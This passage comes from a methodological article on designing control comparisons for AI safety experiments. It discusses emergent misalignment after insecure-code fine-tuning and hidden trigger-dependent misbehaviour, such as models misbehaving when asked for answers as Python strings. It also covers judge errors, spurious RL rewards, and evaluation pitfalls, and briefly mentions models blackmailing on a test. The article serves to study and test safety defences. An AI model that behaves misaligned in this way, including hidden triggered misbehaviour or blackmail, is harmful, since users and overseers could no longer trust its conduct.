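The original comparison still shows that the wording of the training requests changes behaviour on ordinary questions, but not that the educational data is harmless, because GPT-4.1 learned from that data to misbehave when a conversation looked like its training. The explanation based on intent also looks less complete, because if a legitimate purpose had made the insecure code innocent, mentioning such a purpose later should not have brought out misaligned answers.

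The new result has limits. GPT-4o, the model in which Betley and colleagues first reported the effect, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom wording and 0.4% with a coding template. The secure-code models' training data also contained no classroom wording, so their results don't establish whether that wording would become a trigger after training on secure code. Training a model on classroom requests answered with secure code would test this.

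In another model, the educational control caused misalignment even on standard questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both kinds of insecure data and judged 400 answers per arm. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the ordinary insecure data, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. Subtracting the control's rate would make insecure code appear to make the model safer. The harm from both datasets shows up only in a comparison with the original model.

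Behaviour can go undetected in defended models in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, a defence others had proposed. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. An experimenter should therefore list the distinctive features of both arms' training data (format, subject, stated purpose) and test both models with all of them.

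### When the judge misreads damaged answers

The ARC results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that a judge's errors can distort a comparison. After training on one-letter answers, some models gave incoherent replies that Llama Guard judged unsafe. Across Qwen-3-4B's checkpoints, average harmfulness rose with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model (here GPT-2).

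Using an ARC-trained Qwen-3-4B as a control could make a defence look much more effective than it is. Qwen-3-4B had a harmfulness score of 48.74% after plain LoRA training on ARC and 5.75% with SafeLoRA, a gap of 43 points. On GSM8K, where the answers are full sentences, the gap was 1.5 points. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that SafeLoRA also reduced the loss of coherence in Llama models trained on ARC. If it did the same for Qwen, much of the 43-point gap may come from the judge.

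Suppose a share $g$ of a model's answers are meaningless fragments, the judge calls a share $e$ of those unsafe, and a share $h$ of the remaining answers are really harmful. The measured rate is then

$$(1-g)\,h + g\,e$$

If 60% of the control's answers are fragments, the judge flags 70% of those fragments as harmful, and 10% of the control's proper answers are harmful, its measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. A defended model with no fragments and the same 10% rate among its proper answers would appear 36 points safer. The control actually gives harmful help on only 4% of requests, because most of its answers are useless fragments.

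Accuracy on the training task does not reveal this. The plain LoRA model scored 86.89% on ARC, slightly above SafeLoRA's 85.86%, because ARC questions call for a single letter as the answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers to the safety questions. They also suggest rewriting those questions in the format of the training task, for example as multiple choice. A model that repeats one ordinary sentence may still score well on perplexity, so someone should also read a sample of answers from each arm.

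The EMERGE benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* flags a result as possibly confounded if misalignment rises while ability falls by more than five percentage points. The rule excludes ability tests on the subject of the training data. Training on wrong mathematics, for instance, lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points on average, which mainly shows that the models learned what the data taught. The rule identifies suspect results but does not measure how much of the shift in misalignment comes from lost ability.

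### Answers that drop out of the comparison

Removing incoherent answers before calculating the score can create an apparent difference in misbehaviour between the arms where none exists. In a hypothetical test with 50 mild and 50 severe questions, both models misbehave on 10% of the mild questions and 50% of the severe ones whenever they answer coherently. The control answers all 100 coherently and scores 30%. The defended model is incoherent on 40 of the severe questions, and with those removed it scores 10 out of 60, or 17%. The defence seems to have reduced misbehaviour by 13 points, but the control also scores 17% on the same 60 questions.

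EMERGE needed such a check because it excludes answers that a judge rates at 50 or below out of 100 for coherence. Fine-tuning changed the share of answers that passed, which fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. EMERGE therefore recalculated every shift using only the questions that had a score both before and after fine-tuning. The recalculated shifts had a correlation of 1.00 with the originals across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour.

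That is good evidence that filtering did not determine which combinations showed large shifts, but weaker evidence about the size of the shifts, since a correlation of 1.00 would not change if every shift shrank by a fifth. The check also compares each model with its starting point, whereas a claim about a defence requires comparing the defended model with the control on the questions that count in both. Even then, the result covers only those questions, which may be the easier ones.

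Dropping refusals needs more care than dropping nonsense. EMERGE counts refusals for behaviours such as dangerous content, where declining is a good outcome, but drops them for behaviours such as hallucination, where judging requires an answer to compare with the facts. If refusals were dropped from a test of harmful requests, a defence that works by making the model refuse would get no credit.

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Nadaf identified a few directions in a model's internal activations that separate a reckless speaker from a careful one, then added them to the untouched model at increasing strength. The share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned rose to 45.4%. At the next strength it fell because the model was losing coherence, yet 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Someone who saw only the falling rate might have concluded that the stronger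 intervention did less harm.

Experimenters can reveal this problem by reporting the share of dropped answers in each arm. They can also calculate the score twice, counting every dropped answer first as harmless and then as harmful. In the imagined test, the defended model's score would lie between 10% and 50%, which includes the control's 30%.

Researchers can also exclude whole training runs. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with a prompt meant to stop them from adopting Hitler's persona. The prompt failed in one model, which they excluded from the later analysis. This suits their question of whether a model that seems free of the persona can still show it. An estimate of how well the method works would need to include all ten models.

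### Too little room for a difference

When a control already complies with very few harmful requests, a null result is almost no evidence of how the defence would perform against stronger attacks. The experiment also can't detect harm done by the defence if the control complies with nearly every request, because compliance can barely rise any further.

One response is to divide each change by the room available for it, as EMERGE does for increases. The scaled figure is the better summary if training spoils a fixed share of the answers that were still good. If training adds a fixed number of bad answers, the raw difference is better. Usually nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the choice can change the ranking. These are the EMERGE results for deception, averaged over the thirteen misaligned datasets:

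| Model | Rate before training | Raw increase | Scaled increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.401 | 0.353 | 0.587 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.578 | 0.273 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.572 | 0.141 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.703 | 0.123 | 0.425 |

Gemma-3-12B had the largest raw increase, but Ministral had the largest increase after scaling. Gemma-4-31B had the smallest raw increase but ranked above Qwen3-32B after scaling. Scaling also magnifies noise. With a starting rate of 0.703, an error of two points in the raw difference becomes nearly seven points on the scaled measure.

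A defence can lower a rate by no more than the control's own rate. A fall from 60% to 30% and a fall from 4% to 2% both halve the rate, but the second may rest on a handful of answers. Reports should give the raw rates alongside any scaled figure.

A more useful remedy is a test on which the control scores somewhere in the middle. The eight questions from the original emergent-misalignment experiment can miss changes that appear on longer tests. EMERGE's models gave essentially no misaligned answers to these questions after training on insecure code, and none after training on wrong mathematics. On the longer tests, the insecure code had produced a scaled shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and the wrong mathematics had produced a scaled shift of 0.31 in deception.

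### Changes that any training would cause

A measure that responds to fine-tuning in general can appear to respond to the component being tested. Nadaf used a sensitive measure of misalignment, the log-probability that a model assigns to a set of misaligned answers on subjects outside its training data. Training on bad advice and insecure code from four domains raised it by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm). Training on the same number of tokens of harmless data, also from four domains, raised it by 115.2 nats. About nine tenths of the increase therefore did not depend on the data being bad.

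The control makes the remaining 13 nats (95% interval 8.5 to 17.5) interpretable. When a judge scored freely written answers as a second measure, 26.9% were misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one, even though the log-probabilities had moved by similar amounts. Nadaf did not establish why training of any kind raises the log-probabilities.

Answers that the experimenters generate themselves can also introduce an artefact. Nadaf discusses work in which Rao and colleagues trained misaligned models on safe answers to realign them. The models seemed to acquire some immunity, but the safe answers generated for this step differed in length from the other data. Once the lengths matched, the apparent immunity disappeared, although the original misalignment did not. Comparing answer lengths before training, as recommended earlier, would have revealed the problem.

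Other controls mislead by disturbing the model too little. Nadaf also removed the reckless-speaker directions from the model's activations throughout training on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model may hardly use random directions, so removing them may have little effect of any kind. Nadaf points out that the experiment still lacks a control that removes other directions the model uses as heavily as the reckless-speaker ones. Removing the reckless-speaker directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have blocked its ability to play a bad character at all.

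### When the control does as well as the treatment

The best-known case comes from training models to solve mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rewards the model's correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with increasingly uninformative ones. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 49.4% on a test of 500 problems called MATH-500 and gained as follows:

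| What the program rewarded | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random, half of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer with a result in the required box | 13.8 |

An experimenter who left out the random control would credit correct rewards with all 29.1 points, when their correctness accounts for only 7.7. When the random reward was always zero, the model did not change, as the mathematics of the method requires.

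The result depended on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the flawed rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with these rewards, and the OLMo models gained substantially only from correct ones. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods that used little or no correct feedback. Both worked on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others. A control trained on a single model family could therefore have supported the conclusion that random rewards help or that they don't, depending on the family.

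#### What the random rewards changed

Shao and colleagues proposed that training brings out habits from pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. It did this in 65% of answers before training and about 90% or more afterwards. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. If every answer had used code and accuracy with code had stayed the same, the model would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code can therefore explain only about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

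Part of the gain may reflect a starting score that was too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the starting scores in this and similar papers. They argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

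Another explanation for the Qwen gains, given in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that the model's pre-training data contained test problems. On newly made arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped steadily and random ones did not. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are consistent with this. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and a genuine improvement would also produce such questions.

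It is also unclear how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1 but a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002, which favours what the model already tends to write.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They calculate that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal and mainly makes the model's answers less varied, which does not by itself raise accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so contamination of the Qwen-Math models cannot fully explain the effect. Oertell and colleagues, whom they cite, found no consistent gain from random rewards and sometimes a loss. The cause of the 21.4-point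 gain remains unsettled, but the control is no less useful, because the gain did not come from information about which answers were correct.

#### Reading a null difference

When a defended model and its control score the same, the starting score and the confidence interval separate three situations. In these imagined experiments, the figures are refusal rates in percent:

| Start | Control | Defended | Difference (95% interval) | Interpretation |
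|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 61 | 61 | 0 (−2 to 2) | The component adds little here, and neither does the other training |
| 60 | 80 | 80 | 0 (−2 to 2) | Both models gained from something they share |
| 60 | 70 | 73 | 3 (−9 to 15) | The experiment is too small to tell |

The first result comes closest to showing that a defence is useless, but the experimenter should check that the training took effect. In EMERGE, the thirteen misaligned datasets barely changed Qwen3.8-27B, with an average shift of 0.001. EMERGE reports that the model's adapters trained normally, and suggests that LoRA had little influence because it reached the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

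Another result supports the suspicion that the training had little effect. They tested whether models trained to hallucinate also did so on subjects outside the training data. Ministral's scaled shift was 0.995 and Qwen3.8-27B's was 0.000. The hallucination test had only 23 questions, but a similar test for sycophancy, with 71, also showed no change in Qwen3.8-27B. The model may therefore have scored near zero because it resists this form of training, so its score is weaker evidence of whether it would generalise bad behaviour that it had learned.

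In the second situation, the defended model really is safer than the starting model, but the tested component isn't the reason. The control may be the better product if it takes less data or compute. The experimenter needs another control, one that lacks the suspected ingredient, to find out what the two arms share. For Qwen2.5-Math, that control could use a better starting prompt, new problems or a different model family.

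The correct rewards still added 7.7 points on MATH-500, had a clear advantage on AIME 2025 and produced nearly all of the improvement in OLMo. Saying that most of the gain on this model and test does not need correct rewards is therefore a much narrower claim than saying that correct rewards do not work.

The third situation requires more runs, as the earlier calculations show, or a more sensitive measure. Nadaf's judged scores did not show that ordinary insecure code was worse than the educational version. But the first training step on the ordinary version pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The difference was small, about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and it may not last to the end of training. Still, it shows that the judged scores alone could not establish that the datasets were equivalent.

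To claim equivalence, an experimenter has to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. If differences of up to three points are too small to matter, a confidence interval from −2 to 2 supports the claim but one from −9 to 15 does not, even though neither difference is statistically significant.

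## What to do when no exact control can be trained

To train an exact control, researchers need the starting model, all the training data apart from the defence, and enough compute to repeat the run. Outsiders often lack at least one of these. A developer may publish a defended model's weights but keep the training data private. Some closed models are available only through a fine-tuning service, where customers supply examples and the company runs the training. A defence may also be part of a training run so expensive that even the developer will not repeat it.

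For safety training as a whole, the natural control would be a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions without any safety data. According to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), developers don't release these models to the public, and the ones they have may not be entirely free of safety training.

A fine-tuning service still allows a partial control. The customer can submit one dataset that contains the protective examples and another that replaces them with ordinary ones. Both jobs go through the company's hidden steps, so the difference between the models estimates what the protective examples add on that service. The estimate may not apply to fine-tuning elsewhere, and it will be biased if the company's filter removes examples from only one dataset or if the service changes between jobs. Alternating the two kinds of job guards against changes over time. Fraser and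 colleagues put their GPT-4o-mini results in an appendix because they had too little information and control to compare those results directly with the ones from their open models.

### Fourteen released models and their base models

*One Risk Down, Another Up* includes 14 defended models whose weights the defences' developers had published. The researchers compared each one only with its undefended base model. They made 84 comparisons on risks that the defence did not target and set aside 15 where the risk was close to zero. Risk changed significantly in 49 of the other 69 comparisons, and it increased in 41 of those 49.

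The researchers did not train these models themselves. They use them to check whether side effects recur, but not to compare defence strategies, because the models differ in their starting points and training settings. The results support that limited use but do not establish that the defences caused the changes, since mathematics training alone changed similar scores by between −12.5% and +19.9% in the paper's four matched controls. The significance tests do not establish causation either, because their five seeds controlled the sampling of answers, not the training.

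How much this matters depends on the defence. One of the 14 is a Mistral model fine-tuned on gender-balanced instructions to reduce bias, and its misuse score rose by 43.8%. Ordinary instruction training often has this effect, so the gender balancing may have contributed nothing. DAMA, another fairness defence, edits the components of a model that carry stereotypes. The misuse score rose by 32.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 62.4% in the 13-billion-parameter one. The edit is the whole intervention, so the base model is a much closer control for DAMA, although an equally large edit elsewhere in the model might have had the same effect.

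### Many ordinary fine-tunes as a reference

If the defended model's recipe is private, researchers can train many ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model and check whether the defended model stands out. Suppose it refuses 14 percentage points more harmful requests than its base. The researchers train 19 models on a variety of harmless datasets with plausible settings, and the changes in their refusal rates range from −22 to +9 points. The rank-based p-value is

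$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1} = \frac{0+1}{19+1} = \frac{1}{20}$$

where $n$ is the number of ordinary fine-tunes and $k$ is the number whose refusal rate rose at least as much as the defended model's. If the defence did nothing and the 20 models were otherwise exchangeable, the defended model would be equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It would therefore come first one time in 20.

With nine ordinary fine-tunes, the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99. These figures apply to the test in the example, which checks only for an increase in refusals. A test for a change in either direction would need at least 39 ordinary fine-tunes to reach 0.05.

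Ranks also ignore how far apart the changes are, so a defended model 50 points above the rest would get the same p-value. Fitting a normal distribution to the 19 changes takes distance into account. If their average is −6 points and their standard deviation is 8, the one-sided p-value is about 0.013. But this assumes the changes are roughly normally distributed, and ordinary fine-tunes can produce outliers, such as the Ministral model that became misaligned after training on secure code.

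Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. It fails if the private recipe used a higher learning rate or more steps than the ordinary fine-tunes, or if the developer released the best of several attempts. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses the same formula to test whether a language model's knowledge improves predictions from tables of data. It compares the real knowledge with 100 or 200 placebo versions and retunes the method for each placebo, so tuning doesn't favour the real version. Similarly, if the developer chose the best of ten checkpoints by its refusal rate, each ordinary fine-tune should also be the best of ten by that measure.

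The reference set should also include varied datasets and training settings, because nineteen runs on one dataset would capture little more than run-to-run variation. In Hawkins and colleagues' experiments, for instance, adapter strength and training language made a large difference. The researchers should choose the datasets and settings before they see any safety scores.

The average score of three defended models should be compared with averages of three ordinary fine-tunes, because averages vary less than single scores. *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* (2026), a paper on estimating the effects of interventions, follows this rule by comparing the treated group with every untreated group of the same size. It reports no p-value for a result calculated differently from the placebo results. Likewise, a refusal rate from the developer's own judge cannot be ranked among rates from another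 judge.

Published models sometimes provide a small reference set. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer also publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. Five versions had gone through reinforcement learning directly from that base:

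| Training task | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3 |
| Mixture of tasks | 20.2 |
| Code | 25.7 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 |
| General | 55.7 |

Training on instruction following alone cut the rate by almost 29 points, a drop that could easily look like the effect of a defence in a before-and-after comparison. The finished Instruct model, at 3.9%, is safer than all five models. But a comparison with only five models cannot give a p-value below 1/6, and the Instruct model went through more stages of training than they did.

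### Varying the dose

If a defence works, more of it should usually have a larger effect, so a developer can compare versions trained with different amounts of it. This is mainly useful when the developer has trained several versions but none without the defence, because anyone who can train a version without it has an exact control.

In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes three models on 10,000 examples each, including 500, 1,000 and 2,000 refusals respectively. Their attack success rates are 28%, 22% and 10%, compared with 40% for the starting model. The rate falls by 12 points per 1,000 refusals, so a linear extrapolation to zero refusals gives 34%. Of the 30-point drop in the model trained on 2,000 refusals, about 24 points would then come from the refusals and six from the other training.

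The estimate is accurate only if the defence's effect grows linearly with the number of refusals. If the first 200 refusals produced most of the effect, the true control would be well above 34% and the estimate would understate the defence's effect. The total number of examples also has to stay fixed, or a larger dose would mean more training. Scaling a finished adapter up or down is not a substitute, because it changes the effect of the ordinary training along with that of the defence.

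Training with several doses can also show whether a comparison between two defences depends on the amount of data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples containing a refusal, an explanation of the danger, or both. At every size, the models trained on explanations alone wrongly refused the fewest harmless requests. However, this does not show how any of the models compares with one trained without safety examples.

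### Outcomes the defence should not affect

Epidemiologists often cannot run a controlled trial, so they have developed checks for hidden bias. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen adapted one of these, the negative control, from laboratory science in *Negative Controls* (2010). *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative-control outcome. The treatment must not affect it, and it must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest.

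Suppose a defence teaches a model to refuse requests about explosives, and only the base model is available for comparison. Researchers could also measure compliance with requests for hateful jokes, which the defence does not target. If compliance falls by 20 points for explosives and 18 for the jokes, a general shift towards refusal is a likely explanation. If it falls only for explosives, a general effect of training is less likely.

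Both conditions are hard to meet. Training on one kind of refusal can spread to others, and the drop for hateful jokes would then be an effect of the defence. Other safety measures are therefore risky choices, especially as 71% of the comparisons on untargeted risks in the 14 released models showed a significant change. A defence may leave mathematics scores unchanged, but ordinary training may not affect them as it affects refusals. *One Risk Down, Another Up* found that general knowledge scores fell by at most 2.4 points in the 18 defended models its researchers trained. That makes a severe loss of ability unlikely, but it does not rule out a general shift towards compliance.

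The conditions are easier to meet when a defence works only with a trigger, such as a special system prompt. Without the trigger, the model's answers should reflect the ordinary training but little of the defence.

An unchanged outcome can also mislead. Bots and colleagues note that the test may be too small to detect a change, or that two biases may cancel out. They recommend deciding in advance what will count as no change. A change is not conclusive either, because it may come from a bias that does not affect the main result (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*). For example, a judge might misread the hateful jokes but not the answers about explosives. Researchers therefore need to explain why both outcomes should respond alike to ordinary training. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 epidemiology papers, only 4.3% of which gave a reason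 to expect shared biases.

### Intermediate checkpoints

Checkpoints saved between stages of training can show when a behaviour changed. In OLMo 3's Instruct branch, the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during preference training (DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers), and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the rise during preference training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) also found a rise during this stage, from 39.3% to 70.0% harmful answers on a set of role-play prompts. It selected those prompts because they seemed to elicit harmful answers only after preference training, so the size of the rise does not apply to harmful requests in general.

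A stage contains many kinds of data, so finding the stage does not identify the cause. But it does reduce the training needed for a control, because a researcher with the stage's data and the checkpoint from before it can repeat that stage without the suspected component and without redoing the earlier training.

Google DeepMind similarly narrowed down which training stages affect safety in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages. The scores were very similar on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusal and cheating on coding tasks. A control that stops after supervised fine-tuning may therefore be good enough for these measures on Gemini. The comparison does not separate the effect of supervised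 fine-tuning from that of pre-training, and the team does not extend the finding to other model families.

When a defence is part of pre-training, researchers can split the run near its end. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) did this with a small OLMo model. The branches received different data in the last part of pre-training, then identical fine-tuning, so differences between the finished branches can be attributed to that last part. This is a full control for data added late, but it does not show what the same data would do if present from the start.

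An earlier checkpoint is a poor replacement for a control that has completed the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) directly measured how much worse it is, in an experiment that was not about defences. The task was to detect whether certain texts had been in OLMo 2's training data by comparing the model's predictions with those of a reference model. Accuracy is given as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the number of pairs of texts needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data.

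| Reference model | Accuracy (AUC) | Pairs of texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Separate run of the same recipe, different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Exact control | 0.767 | 13 |

The earlier checkpoint provided only 39% of the exact control's advantage over guessing, while the separate run provided 92%. The checkpoint had missed the ordinary training of the last stage as well as the texts in question. An outsider who retrained a model would probably get less than 92%, because they would have to reconstruct the data mixture, while the separate run used exactly the same mixture as the control.

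### A smaller experiment with a full control

When the released model is too expensive to retrain, the developer can test the defence in a smaller or shorter run that includes a proper control. OpenAI has published several such experiments.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with a matched control trained without the safety component. Both started from the same model and used the same amount of compute. The control's reinforcement learning used only the standard data, while 5% of the other model's data consisted of conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. After correction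 for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the trait rewards improved seven. The conversations alone therefore do not seem to explain the gain. However, the error bars do not cover variation between training runs.

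The same paper's evidence on resistance to later attack is weaker. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the model from before reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't use the matched control, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long run of reinforcement learning might have produced the smaller drop. Putting the matched control through the same harmful fine-tuning would test that.

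*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares refusal training with safe-completion training in a controlled pair of models and a production pair. Safe-completion training rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can, instead of teaching it only when to refuse. The controlled pair used a setup like that of o4-mini and differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair was o3, trained to refuse, and GPT-5, trained with safe completions. These two models also differed in architecture, data and ability.

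| | Controlled pair | Production pair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people rated safe, refusal training | 87% | 85% |
| Answers people rated safe, safe completions | 90% | 90% |
| Reduction in clearly unsafe answers | 33% | 50% |

Both pairs favour safe completions, but the benefit appears larger in the production pair. On openly malicious requests, an automated judge found that GPT-5 was 10 percentage points safer than o3, while the controlled models were about equally safe. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn the method better, but GPT-5's other improvements could explain the larger gap just as well. The controlled result is therefore the more cautious estimate of the method's own effect. Both controlled models had safety training, so the experiment compares two kinds of safety training and does not show what happens without any.

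Results from small experiments do not always hold at larger scale. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) reported that training on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems made models better aligned, while documents about misbehaving ones made them worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) repeated part of this experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, comparing versions trained on 230,000 documents of the first kind, 230,000 of the second, or none. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the order the earlier results predict, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, both versions trained on documents scored at least as well as the one trained without them. On agentic tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly.

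Without the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI, the better conversation scores would have seemed to come from the good examples. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

Researchers can also test a substitute method in a small experiment before relying on it. *CleanScore* (2026) developed an audit to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions, then tested it on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each model was trained with and without the questions, using ten seeds per condition. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the audit's estimate had the right sign, but its confidence interval included zero because runs varied about four times as much as for SmolLM2-360M. Researchers could similarly test whether a reference set of ordinary fine-tunes separates a defence known to work from one known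 to be useless.

### Questions for judging a published claim

The questions below are listed in the order they should be asked, because more runs or better statistics cannot fix a poor comparison. The answer that should lower confidence follows each question.

1. What does the claim credit to the defence? An improvement that the evidence attributes only to the finished model.
2. What is the defended model compared with? Only its starting model, or a different release.
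3. How does the control's training data differ from the defended model's? In length, style, subject or number of refusals as well as in the defence, or the researchers do not say.
4. Did both models have the same training and tuning effort? The paper says only that they were "identically fine-tuned", or the researchers tried many settings for the defence and one for the control.
5. If there is no exact control, why is the substitute comparable? The researchers give no reason, or chose the substitute after seeing the scores.
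6. How many independent training runs does each arm have? One, with error bars that cover only prompts or sampled answers, and an effect of a few points.
7. Did the researchers test the difference between the arms? No, they tested each arm against the starting model.
8. Could damaged answers explain the score? The paper reports neither coherence nor general ability, or one arm lost many more answers to filtering.
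9. When did the researchers choose the measure, judge and checkpoint? After seeing the results, or by a rule that favoured the defended model.
10. How different are the test prompts from the defence's training data? Hardly at all. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve a separate alignment assessment.
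11. If the defence is meant to survive later fine-tuning, did the control go through the same fine-tuning? No, or the researchers attacked a different comparison model.
12. Does the result hold for other model families and at the scale where people will use it? The researchers tested one small model but make a general claim.
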